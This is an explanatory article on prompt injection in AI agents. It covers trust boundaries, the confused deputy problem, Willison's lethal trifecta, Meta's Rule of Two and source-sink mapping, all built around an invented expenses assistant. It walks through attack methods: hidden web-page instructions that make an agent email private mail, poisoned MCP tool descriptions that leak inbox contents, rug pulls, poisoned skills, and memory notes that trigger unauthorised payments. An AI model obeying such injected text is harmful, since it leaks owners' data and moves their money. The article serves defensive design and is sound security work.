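# Prompt injection across trust boundaries in AI agent systems: privilege escalation, covert channels and how to limit them

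## How AI agents work and what a trust boundary is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker gets the model to read text that makes it do what the attacker wants. In a simple chatbot, the result may be no worse than an odd answer. The harm can be greater with an AI agent, which is an LLM that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service, and acts on what they return. An agent acts with its owner's authority, meaning everything its tools and credentials technically allow it to do. Its ordinary work also involves reading text from people who have none of that authority, such as the author of a web page or the sender of an email.

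A trust boundary is a point where content or requests pass between parties with different authority or reliability, such as a login page. In conventional software, code at the boundary can usually check what comes through. In an agent, outside text and the owner's instructions end up in the same block of input, and the model produces its next action from all of it.

### One cycle of an agent

A language model only produces text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools and applies permissions. All the text the model gets for one step is called the context.

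Suppose an employee asks an expenses assistant to file a claim for a hotel stay, and the receipt is in the employee's email. The harness first builds the context from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the employee's request and any notes that the system keeps from earlier sessions. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its parameters, in this case a mailbox search for this week's messages from the hotel. The call has no effect until the harness applies whatever permission checks its developer wrote and runs the search with credentials that the harness holds. The harness then adds the result, including the full text of the email, to the context and runs the model again. The model's input now includes text written by the hotel, or by somebody posing as the hotel. The cycle repeats until the model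 produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the same loop in six steps because they count two optional ones: a lookup in a document database (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and written-out reasoning before the model picks a tool. Their grading of inputs by trust is more useful for a defender. They class prompts from the developer and the user as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. They class retrieval databases and training data as partly trusted, since most research assumes these are safe but some attacks go through them. An agent keeps such different material in one context with textual separators in between, whereas a conventional program would take it in through separate interfaces.

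Content crosses a trust boundary inward when a tool result joins the context, and a request crosses one outward when the harness runs a tool call. The harness handles both crossings, but the call it receives contains only a name and parameters, with no record of which text in the context led to it. A payment the employee asked for can therefore look identical to one caused by a line in an email.

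### What a role label does

The harness divides the context into messages, each with a role. The system message carries the developer's standing instructions, user messages carry requests, assistant messages hold the model's earlier output, and tool messages hold the results of tool calls. Special markers in the token stream show where each message begins and ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) adds a role for the model's reasoning and describes how developers intend the roles to be ranked. System instructions should take priority over the user's, and the model may use tool output as information but should never follow it as instructions.

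A parser, the component that works out the structure of a piece of code, enforces that sort of distinction by rule. Once a correct parser has classed some text as a quoted string, the text stays a string whatever it contains. A role label, by contrast, is just more input to the model's prediction. Training makes the model likely to give the label the weight the developer wants, but can't guarantee it.

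Ye and colleagues found that role labels can have little effect on how a model internally represents text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained simple classifiers ("probes") to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Only the label varied, so the probes could learn nothing else. The probes then identified the roles in a new, correctly labelled conversation, which showed that labels do register inside the model. But when the researchers changed the labels in that conversation, an exchange about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b, the probe's results depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the labels. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning with correct labels, 83 percent with every label removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation relabelled as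 user text. In that last case, it gave the same passages a 2 percent probability of being user text.

The same pattern appears in agents' behaviour, which is stronger evidence than one conversation with one model. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most. In a separate test, the researchers reworded injected text to keep its argument but remove the style of the role it imitated, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The second result is more informative because the test changed only the suspected cause, the style of the text.

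In the same paper, however, a familiar kind of injection, hidden in a web page that an agent had to summarise, succeeded in only 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model but one. Ye and colleagues argue that the models have learned to recognise known attacks without learning to track where text comes from, which would explain why a less familiar imitation succeeded in 56 to 70 percent of attempts. Whether or not they are right, a good score against known attacks is poor evidence that a model will resist a new one.

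The same goes for rules that a developer writes into the system message. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this hidden text, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). It also advises them to keep credentials out of the text and never rely on it alone to control who may do what.

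### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system as its user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the agent and leaves the text somewhere the agent will read it while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV calling for approval, and the model treats it as an instruction.

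Who is at risk depends largely on whether the attacker is direct or indirect. A direct attacker already has the authority the system grants its users, so much of the danger comes from what the agent can do that its users can't. For example, a public support chatbot may be able to open every customer's record. An indirect attacker may start with no authority, and the victim is often a user who only asked for a summary.

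Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. Willison (2025) credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term four months before he did. Those early examples were mostly direct. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave the first systematic account of it. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications built for the purpose, and sorted the possible harms using categories from ordinary computer security, such as data theft, fraud, intrusion and malware. They also claimed that a model which processes retrieved text is doing something like running arbitrary code. This comparison fits a present-day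 agent with a shell and a mailbox rather well, though it may have seemed strained in early 2023, when few products could do much beyond search and summarise.

Definitions of prompt injection still vary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), in its account of OWASP's latest list, defines it more broadly as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. An injection under this definition needs no attacker. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding what to defend, because applying it means asking who could have written the text and what they would gain.

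### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran the same compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run), stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission, called the "home files license", to write to files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there because it had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

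Every component had worked as designed. The user had no right to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's right. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, one from the user who ran it and one from its licence. The compiler had no way to specify which authority applied to a given write. When authority is attached to a program instead of to a request, every request the program makes carries all of the program's authority, whoever was behind it. A confused deputy, in Hardy's sense, is a program tricked into using its own authority for a party that lacks it.

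Hardy also considered the obvious fixes, and similar ones come up for agents. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and the list would need updating whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. This solved the immediate problem, but some applications later needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

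An agent that uses one set of credentials for all its work has the same problem as the compiler. The expenses assistant can file claims because employees need it to, but its credential works equally well whether a claim comes from an employee or from a stranger's email. The compiler at least had separate code for writing statistics and debugging output, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which was which. A language model has no separate routines of that kind to attach authority to, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He says designers should assume that an injection could do the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do.

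### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, and the analogy has since misled people about how to prevent it. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a user's input into a string of SQL, an attacker can enter a fragment of SQL in the name field and get the database to execute it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database takes the query's structure from the first part alone and treats the name as a value, so nothing in the name can become a command, whether or not anyone recognises the attack.

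In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for named blocks of data. A version of GPT-3 already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but injections in the input still succeeded. Separating the two in the interface had not made the model process them differently. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the models' current architecture.

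According to David C, a model does not distinguish internally between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to prioritize instructions, or scan for attacks. He recommends some of these techniques to make attacks harder, but each adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection has been. The technology is still changing, so this forecast could be wrong. But the probe results are consistent with it, and developers who need a secure system now can't wait to see whether it is right.

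Even with a new architecture, agents would often have to act on what they read. Wang and colleagues point to tasks such as following a configuration file or choosing between two actions based on what a tool returns. They found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress this kind of input, but fail on tasks that depend on it. Unlike a database, which never needs to take direction from a customer's surname, an agent whose owner has said "do what the support ticket asks" has to take some direction from the ticket, and it is hard to specify how much.

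### Four outcomes that people run together

Unintended tool use, the broadest of the four, is any tool call an agent makes that its owner did not want. It can happen without an attacker, for example when an expenses assistant misreads a date and files the same claim twice.

An agent has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to one or more of excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In one of OWASP's examples, an extension that should read only the current user's documents connects with an account that can open every user's. In another, an extension deletes documents without asking the user to confirm.

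Privilege escalation means that somebody gains the effect of authority they were not given, here by steering an agent that has it. If a supplier's email leads the expenses assistant to approve the supplier's own invoice, the supplier has escalated its privileges, even though no data has left the company and the approval tool has worked as its developer intended.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised sending of data out of a system. It often accompanies privilege escalation, but it does not require excessive agency. An assistant that has to look up bank details and answer suppliers' emails may have only the permissions it needs, yet it can still email the bank details to the wrong supplier. Removing surplus permissions is worth doing for other reasons, but it does not prevent this kind of exfiltration.

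These outcomes appear on two lists that OWASP maintains. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) covers agents, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The latest list for language-model applications came out in August 2026. Prompt injection is first on that list, and its nearest counterpart on the agentic list is ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. Both lists mix causes with outcomes, so the table gives the closest entry for each outcome, and some placements are a matter of judgement.

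| Outcome | Agentic applications (December 2025) | Language-model applications (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended tool use | ASI02, Tool Misuse | No. 3, Excessive Agency |
| Excessive agency | No entry of its own; it worsens ASI02 and ASI03 | No. 3, Excessive Agency |
| Privilege escalation | ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse | No entry of its own; closest is No. 3, through excessive permissions |
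| Exfiltration | No entry of its own; an example under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | No. 2, Sensitive Information Disclosure |

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten, the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, said in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. They disagree on prompt injection, which would not make the top ten on raw incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if people tend to file an incident under its result, such as a leak or a deleted record, and never trace the text that caused it.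 In either case, it still makes sense to follow OWASP's advice to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

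## Mapping the trust boundaries of an agent system

To restrict an agent sensibly, its developers need to know which outsiders can influence it and what those outsiders could make it do. They can work this out by mapping the system in five steps:

1. List the parties and the authority each one has.
2. List every source, meaning a place where an outsider can put content that the agent reads.
3. List every sink, meaning an action that can cause harm or release data.
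4. Draw the paths from sources to sinks.
5. Mark who can write to each source.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to map the system as it actually operates, because design documents tend to simplify it. Microsoft also treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, because assumptions about trust build up there as software retrieves, transforms and reuses text. Teams can follow this advice by saving the full context from several real runs and tracing each passage to its source.

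### The expenses assistant

The expenses assistant is invented, but its design is ordinary. Employees interact with a main agent, which reads mail, web pages, shared documents and its own memory (the notes it keeps between sessions). It can also send mail, fetch web addresses, write to memory and request payments.

It also passes work to two subagents, which are agents that receive their tasks from another agent. The research subagent has web access and looks up things like hotel rates. The payments subagent may make up to 20 payments a day, each of up to 5,000 dollars.

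### Applying the five steps

The parties here are the company, its employees, the three agents, and outsiders such as hotels and suppliers. For each agent, the map should record what it can technically do and what the company wants it to do, because these often differ. The payments subagent can move 100,000 dollars a day, but the company only wants it to pay genuine claims and invoices. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new legal commitment that isn't part of its task.

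The second step can use the test in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which defines a source as a tool call whose output enters the agent's context and may carry data an attacker controls. The main agent has four sources: mail, web pages, shared documents and memory. The test depends on who could have written the output, however reliable the tool is. For example, the company's mail server may work perfectly and still deliver a stranger's email.

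The main agent also has four sinks: sending mail, fetching web addresses, writing to memory and requesting payments. Fetching an address is easy to leave out because it looks like reading, but the request goes to a server that an outsider may own, and the address itself can contain private data. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) analyses data flows in both directions through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A request can carry an attacker's input into a sensitive operation, and the reply can bring untrusted content back to the agent. A web tool should therefore be listed as both a source and a sink.

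In the fourth step, the team draws a line from each source to each sink that the same agent can use. Because the model works from its whole context, a sentence in an email can influence any call the agent can make, even if none of the email's words appear in the call. An email could, for example, lead the assistant to pay a genuine invoice twice. *Ghost in the Agent* includes a benchmark of 400 scenarios, some of which involve this kind of influence.

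The last step often changes the map most, because people other than a source's usual author may be able to write to it.

| Source | Who normally writes to it | Who else can get text into it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Colleagues and known suppliers | Anyone who has the address |
| Web pages | The site's owner | Anyone who can post a comment or review there |
| Shared documents | Employees | Guests with editing rights, and anyone whose text an employee pastes in |
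| Memory | The main agent | Anyone who can write to the other three sources |

More parties can get text into memory than into any other part of the system, although no outsider can open it. The main agent writes notes there after reading mail, web pages and documents, so text from any of them can end up in a note.

### Why the number of paths matters less than which ones remain

With four sources and four sinks, the main agent has 16 paths. Suppose the company no longer lets it make payment requests, because it reads outside content. Employees instead enter the payee and amount in a form that goes straight to the payments subagent. The main agent then has three sinks and 12 paths.

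The company could also have cut the number of paths from 16 to 12 by removing the ability to write to memory, but a stranger's email could then still trigger payments of up to 100,000 dollars a day. Both designs have the same count because every path counts equally, however dangerous it is. The count also depends on how finely the team divides its sources. Listing the inbox and the spam folder separately would add paths without adding risk.

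A count can also miss a path that takes more than one step. Suppose a developer later changes the payment form to fill in the supplier's bank details from the assistant's memory. An email could then lead the main agent to store a false account number, and the form could use it a week later. The main agent would still have 12 paths, but outside text could influence payments again.

Ranking the paths by the harm they allow is more useful. OpenAI's guide suggests looking for the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. In the original design, that could be a day's payments. With the form in place and no bank details coming from memory, it is probably a leak of private mail, because any stranger can write to the mailbox and the agent can send its contents to anyone.

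Whether the company can undo the harm also matters, because a bank statement sent to a stranger can't be taken back the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, recommends scrutinising sinks that send something outward or can't be reversed, and letting agents work more freely where changes are easy to undo.

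Microsoft recommends using impact to decide what to deal with first, and likelihood to decide how. It warns against discounting a severe path by multiplying its impact by a low likelihood, because something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a large enough system. The expenses assistant will never have that many interactions, but a low accident rate offers it little protection, because an attacker can choose the unlikely input on purpose and send it repeatedly.

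### The lethal trifecta

A full map takes time, but a rule of thumb can give a quicker first answer. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending them the private data.

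The expenses assistant has all three. The mailbox alone provides two, because it holds private correspondence and accepts mail from anyone. Moving payment requests to a form doesn't change this, because the main agent can still send mail and fetch web addresses. The rule correctly identifies both designs as vulnerable to data theft.

The rule is especially useful when people connect tools that look safe individually. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) identified 121 MCP servers with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that has network access. Only 2 servers offered all three, so a company that reviewed each server separately would rarely see the full combination. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer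 support system. An injection in any one of them could expose data from all the others.

It can be hard to decide what counts as private data. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes cases in which an agent combines harmless pieces of information, such as a person's name, location and schedule, into something sensitive. The expenses assistant could combine a hotel booking with a shared calendar and reveal when an employee's home will be empty.

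The trifecta only covers data theft. Suppose the company stops the main agent from sending mail or fetching web addresses and switches off the research subagent, but lets the main agent request payments again. The assistant would pass the trifecta test because it cannot communicate externally, but a supplier's email could still cause it to pay 5,000 dollars for work nobody ordered.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, broaden the trifecta's third condition to cover any agent that can take external actions, such as sending emails, modifying databases or writing to persistent memory. The payment example would count as unsafe under their version. However, "lethal trifecta" now refers to two rules, and a team that uses the name should say which one it means.

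### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers more than data theft. Meta adapted it from the trifecta and from *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the guideline to 2019. It tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

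Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter something, for example by making a payment) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve what it does, or the developer must provide some other reliable check. Meta presents this as a rule to follow until research produces a dependable way to detect and refuse injections.

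The expenses assistant has all three properties, with or without payment requests. Meta describes a similar agent, which manages a user's email, and suggests a way to give up each property. The table applies the same options to the assistant.

| Property to give up | Meta's suggestion for the email agent | Consequence for the expenses assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Process mail only from trustworthy senders | It can't read a receipt from an unfamiliar hotel |
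| Sensitive access | Give it no sensitive data or systems | It can't search an employee's mail for receipts |
| Changing state or communicating externally | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | An employee must confirm payments and most outgoing mail |

Only the last option leaves the assistant able to do its job. But confirming payments and mail is not enough, because fetching a web address counts as external communication and writing to memory changes state. Meta suggests letting a travel assistant fetch only web addresses from trusted sources, and none that it constructs itself. The expenses assistant would need a similar limit, and some control over what it writes to memory.

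Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state could do harm even without access to sensitive systems or private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive category covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without that access could act only somewhere like a sandbox, where its actions would have no serious consequences. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

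Ayzenberg's answer resolves the objection, but it also means the result depends on how a team classifies its systems. For example, if an agent only reads suppliers' invoices and requests payments, a reviewer who looks for private data might find two of the three properties and approve it. On Ayzenberg's reading, the agent has all three because the payment system itself is sensitive.

Memory causes a different problem, because the rule applies within a session. On Monday, the assistant reads web pages and writes notes to memory, with no access to anything sensitive. On Tuesday, in a new session, it opens those notes, reads the finance department's files and requests a payment, but takes in no new outside content. Each session seems to have only two properties, yet the author of a web page may have influenced the payment. Tuesday's session breaks the rule only if the team counts memory as an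 untrustworthy input.

Meta says that developers should focus on breaking the chain from untrustworthy input through sensitive access to harmful action. It also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The outside text is still in its context then, so this arrangement is safe only if the agent cannot regain that ability.

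The rule also does little about bad advice. Suppose the assistant can read mail and private documents but can't act on anything. It reads a forged email and tells an employee that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the employee pays the new account. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's answers from the rule, treating it as one of the less serious outcomes of prompt injection. If the assistant deals with payments, such misinformation could cost as much as an unauthorised transfer.

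### OpenAI's source-and-sink framing

Both rules assess an agent as a whole, so they can't show which of its paths needs attention. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses source-sink analysis, an established method in software security, to identify those paths. In OpenAI's description, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The defender can leave both in place and put a control between them.

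The words "in the wrong context" make this more precise than a list of forbidden tools. An assistant can safely email an employee their own receipt, but emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger is dangerous. The map should therefore record what each sink may send or change, and for whom, instead of having a single entry for "send mail".

OpenAI concentrates on consequences because, it says, successful attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. It describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, written as an ordinary-looking work email, that succeeded in 50 percent of tests with one specific user request. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text usually miss such attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary background.

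OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it uses a separate system to limit how much the worker can pay out. This approach works well for the expenses assistant if the limit fits the task. A cap of 5,000 dollars per payment would stop a single larger payment, but an attacker could still ask for 20 smaller ones. OpenAI's August guide therefore tells teams to trace each path from low-trust content to a serious effect and identify the independent boundary that limits it; a path without one is open to attack.

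Even a strict boundary stops only actions the company has forbidden. Bhattarai and Vu separate this kind of security from overall safety, which also includes harm through permitted actions. For example, an assistant that may pay approved suppliers could still pay an inflated invoice from one of them.

### Text that teams wrongly count as trusted

A team can follow all five steps and still draw a wrong map if it leaves out a source. This usually happens when the team labels text by the system that delivered it instead of by who wrote it.

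Memory is an easy trust boundary to miss because the agent writes it. Wang and colleagues found that attackers now hide injected text in agents' memory and log files. A map with this mistake has an arrow into memory but no arrow back to the agent. While the agent is running, one warning sign is strange behaviour in a session where it has read nothing from outside.

Shared memory can also leak information between users even without an attacker. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent that learns one researcher's preferred methods and saves them in a group's shared notes. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent reveals the researcher's unpublished work. If several employees share the expenses assistant's memory, the map should also show a boundary between those employees.

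Tool descriptions create two security problems. First, the harness puts each description in the agent's context, so an outside maintainer of a tool can write text that the agent reads. Second, developers use descriptions to set rules. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of common mistakes in MCP servers, lists "tool description as policy" among them. If the 5,000-dollar limit exists only in the payment tool's description, nothing enforces it when the model ignores that text. A developer can easily check for this mistake by calling the tool directly with a request for 6,000 dollars and seeing whether the server refuses it.

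File names can also carry injected instructions. Anyone who emails an attachment chooses its name, and an agent that lists the folder where it is saved reads that name even if it never opens the file. A map is therefore wrong if it marks the contents of files as untrusted but treats the tool that lists them as safe.

Logs often contain text that outsiders typed, though they look trustworthy because the company's own software produces them. When a payment fails, the error message may include the supplier's name and the reference from its invoice. If an employee asks the assistant why the payment failed, the assistant will read both. A log labelled "internal" is therefore worth checking for text that outsiders wrote.

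Teams are probably most tempted to trust other agents' replies, since having a subagent do the risky reading looks like a security improvement. Suppose the company lets only the research subagent read web pages. The team removes web pages from the main agent's list of sources, which reduces the count from 16 to 12. But the subagent's replies summarise those pages, so the people who wrote the pages can still influence the main agent. MCP-38 includes this threat, in which one compromised agent contaminates the context that others rely on. *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides from the TROOPERS security conference, gives messages between agents their own zone on the map and treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary.

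Teams also have to redraw the map when the system changes. OpenAI's August guide points out that a connector that can only read data today may gain the ability to change it in an update. The guide recommends blocking such new actions until their owner has reviewed them, and testing tools in combination as well as separately. In the original expenses assistant, one new sink would add four paths, even if nobody at the company had changed any code.

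## How outside content comes to steer an agent

A map shows which actions outside text can reach, but not how the text causes them. An attacker can hide instructions in content that the agent retrieves, write them into a tool's description or an add-on, or get them into storage that the agent will read in a later session. An attacker can also supply false data that contains no instructions. Each route leaves different evidence in the trace, the saved record of what entered the context and which tools the harness ran. The trace is often the only place to see the attack, because the agent's final answer may show no sign of it.

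### Instructions hidden in retrieved content

Suppose an employee asks the expenses assistant for the cancellation terms on a hotel's website. An attacker who can edit one page of that site, and controls nothing else, has added a paragraph that visitors can't see. In it, the attacker claims that the hotel must verify the booking and asks for the employee's recent correspondence to be sent to a given address. If the attack works, the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, and its next tool call sends an email.

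The trace then shows a request for information, a page fetch and an outgoing email that nobody asked for. The recipient's address is usually the most telling detail, because it appears in the fetched page but not in the employee's request. Investigators can only make that comparison if the harness saved the text exactly as the model received it, since opening the page in a browser may not reveal the injection. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 15,387 injections on public websites and found about 70 percent of them in places browsers don't display, such as comments in a page's code. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, but only 236 of those were visible when the researchers loaded the pages. Most of the rest were concealed or no longer there.

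How the harness converts a web page partly determines whether hidden text affects the model. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 pages, each with a different injection, and asked 13 models to summarise them in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of trials with plain text, but in only 1.1 percent with the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. This is probably because plain text drops the styling that hid the passage, so the passage looks like any other sentence. Raw server responses had the lowest rate, 0.2 percent, but about a quarter of those trials ended in an error because the input was too long for some models. A snapshot therefore looks like the better choice for most agents.

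Injections can also arrive in content other than web pages. According to a Hacker News article on newer attacks, the security firm Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that a public issue on the code-hosting site GitHub could steer an agent into leaking a private repository. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed a month later, could be exploited with just an email. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes a case called DockerDash, in which the injection was in the metadata of a Docker image, a packaged piece of software. When Docker's AI assistant inspected the image, which is normally a precaution, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

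### Poisoned tool descriptions and agent skills

An attacker can also get text into the context before the agent retrieves anything. Each tool's name, description and input format are already there, and whoever runs the MCP server writes all three.

Suppose the expenses assistant uses an outside currency converter. The converter's description says that an accurate conversion requires the text of recent supplier emails, in a field for background information. The model treats this as documentation. It searches the mailbox, calls the converter with the emails in the extra field, and gives the employee the correct answer. The assistant has permission to make both calls, so the only unusual thing in the trace is that a request to convert euros to dollars contains several pages of emails.

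*The Model Context Problem*, an article on the risks of MCP, credits Invariant Labs with discovering this attack, known as tool poisoning. It also reports the results of MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025 that tried 1,312 malicious test cases on 20 agents. The attacks succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models tended to be more susceptible because they followed instructions better. Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but a better model may not fix the problem if it also follows malicious instructions better.

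A poisoned tool may not appear among the calls, because its description can change how the model uses a different tool. A useful trace therefore includes every tool description and input format that was in the context. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* describes 114 malicious MCP servers built to study such attacks, and points out that an attacker can use descriptions, input formats and tool responses, or chain several together. A reviewer who reads only the descriptions will miss some of these attacks.

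Tool descriptions can also change after someone has approved the server, a trick known as a rug pull. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, describe a simple program that stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved tool and raises an alarm if the tool changes. It also looks for suspicious wording. It caught all 20 poisoned tools they had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones, though 20 examples they made themselves are an easy test. They warn that an attack in plain language could get through, and that the program would accept a server that was already poisoned when they first approved it.

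That last gap may be large. The security vendor Ox Security reported that 82 percent of MCP servers (presumably of those it had flagged) were malicious in the first version it saw, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If that is typical, fingerprints catch only the minority of attacks that arrive in an update, and the first review has to catch the rest.

Agent skills carry a similar risk. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, such as preparing travel claims under one country's tax rules. A model that obeys a poisoned web page wrongly treats outside text as instructions. But the model is supposed to follow a skill, so if the skill is poisoned, the mistake happened earlier, when somebody installed it.

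An agent's actions are harder to trace to a skill than to an MCP tool. According to Help Net Security, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, argues that defenders can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back, but can only see that a skill loaded. If the agent later deletes a file, defenders can only guess whether a line in the skill caused it. One advantage of skills is that they are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand, whereas many MCP servers fetch their newest version every time the agent starts.

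Figures on dangerous skills often count careless mistakes together with malice. Snyk, which sells software security tools, found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.82 percent of those it examined, but these flaws include passwords left in the text and careless handling of outside content. Human reviewers confirmed only 76 malicious payloads. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also covers both malicious and merely vulnerable skills. It draws on a manual review of hundreds of skills to sort the threats into eight categories, and checks for them with fixed rules and language models.

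### Poisoned memory and document stores

An attack through memory takes at least two sessions. In the first, the expenses assistant reads an attacker-controlled email from a supplier, which says that the company has agreed to pay the supplier's invoices without a purchase order. The assistant saves this as a note about the supplier. Three weeks later, an employee asks it to clear the outstanding invoices. The harness loads the note, the model treats it as company practice, and the assistant requests a payment without any further action by the attacker.

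The trace of the second session shows a memory lookup followed by a payment, with no outside content. The cause is in the earlier trace, where the assistant wrote to memory soon after reading the email. To connect the two traces, an investigator needs a record, for each note, of the session in which it was written and what the assistant had read by then.

Storage also improves the attacker's odds. The injection has to work only once, when the agent writes the note, and every later session that loads the note is another chance to cause harm. Deleting the email doesn't delete the note. The note may also be harder to recognise as malicious than the email was, since the agent wrote it in its own words and may have dropped any suspicious phrasing. To clean up, the company has to find every note from sessions that read the email, and then any notes the agent based on those.

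Document stores have the same problem, but an outsider's text can enter them without an agent writing anything. The software that searches a store typically picks passages that resemble the user's question, so an attacker can write a passage to match a question they expect. In 10 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the attacker hides the text among legitimate material, such as in a document store or a log.

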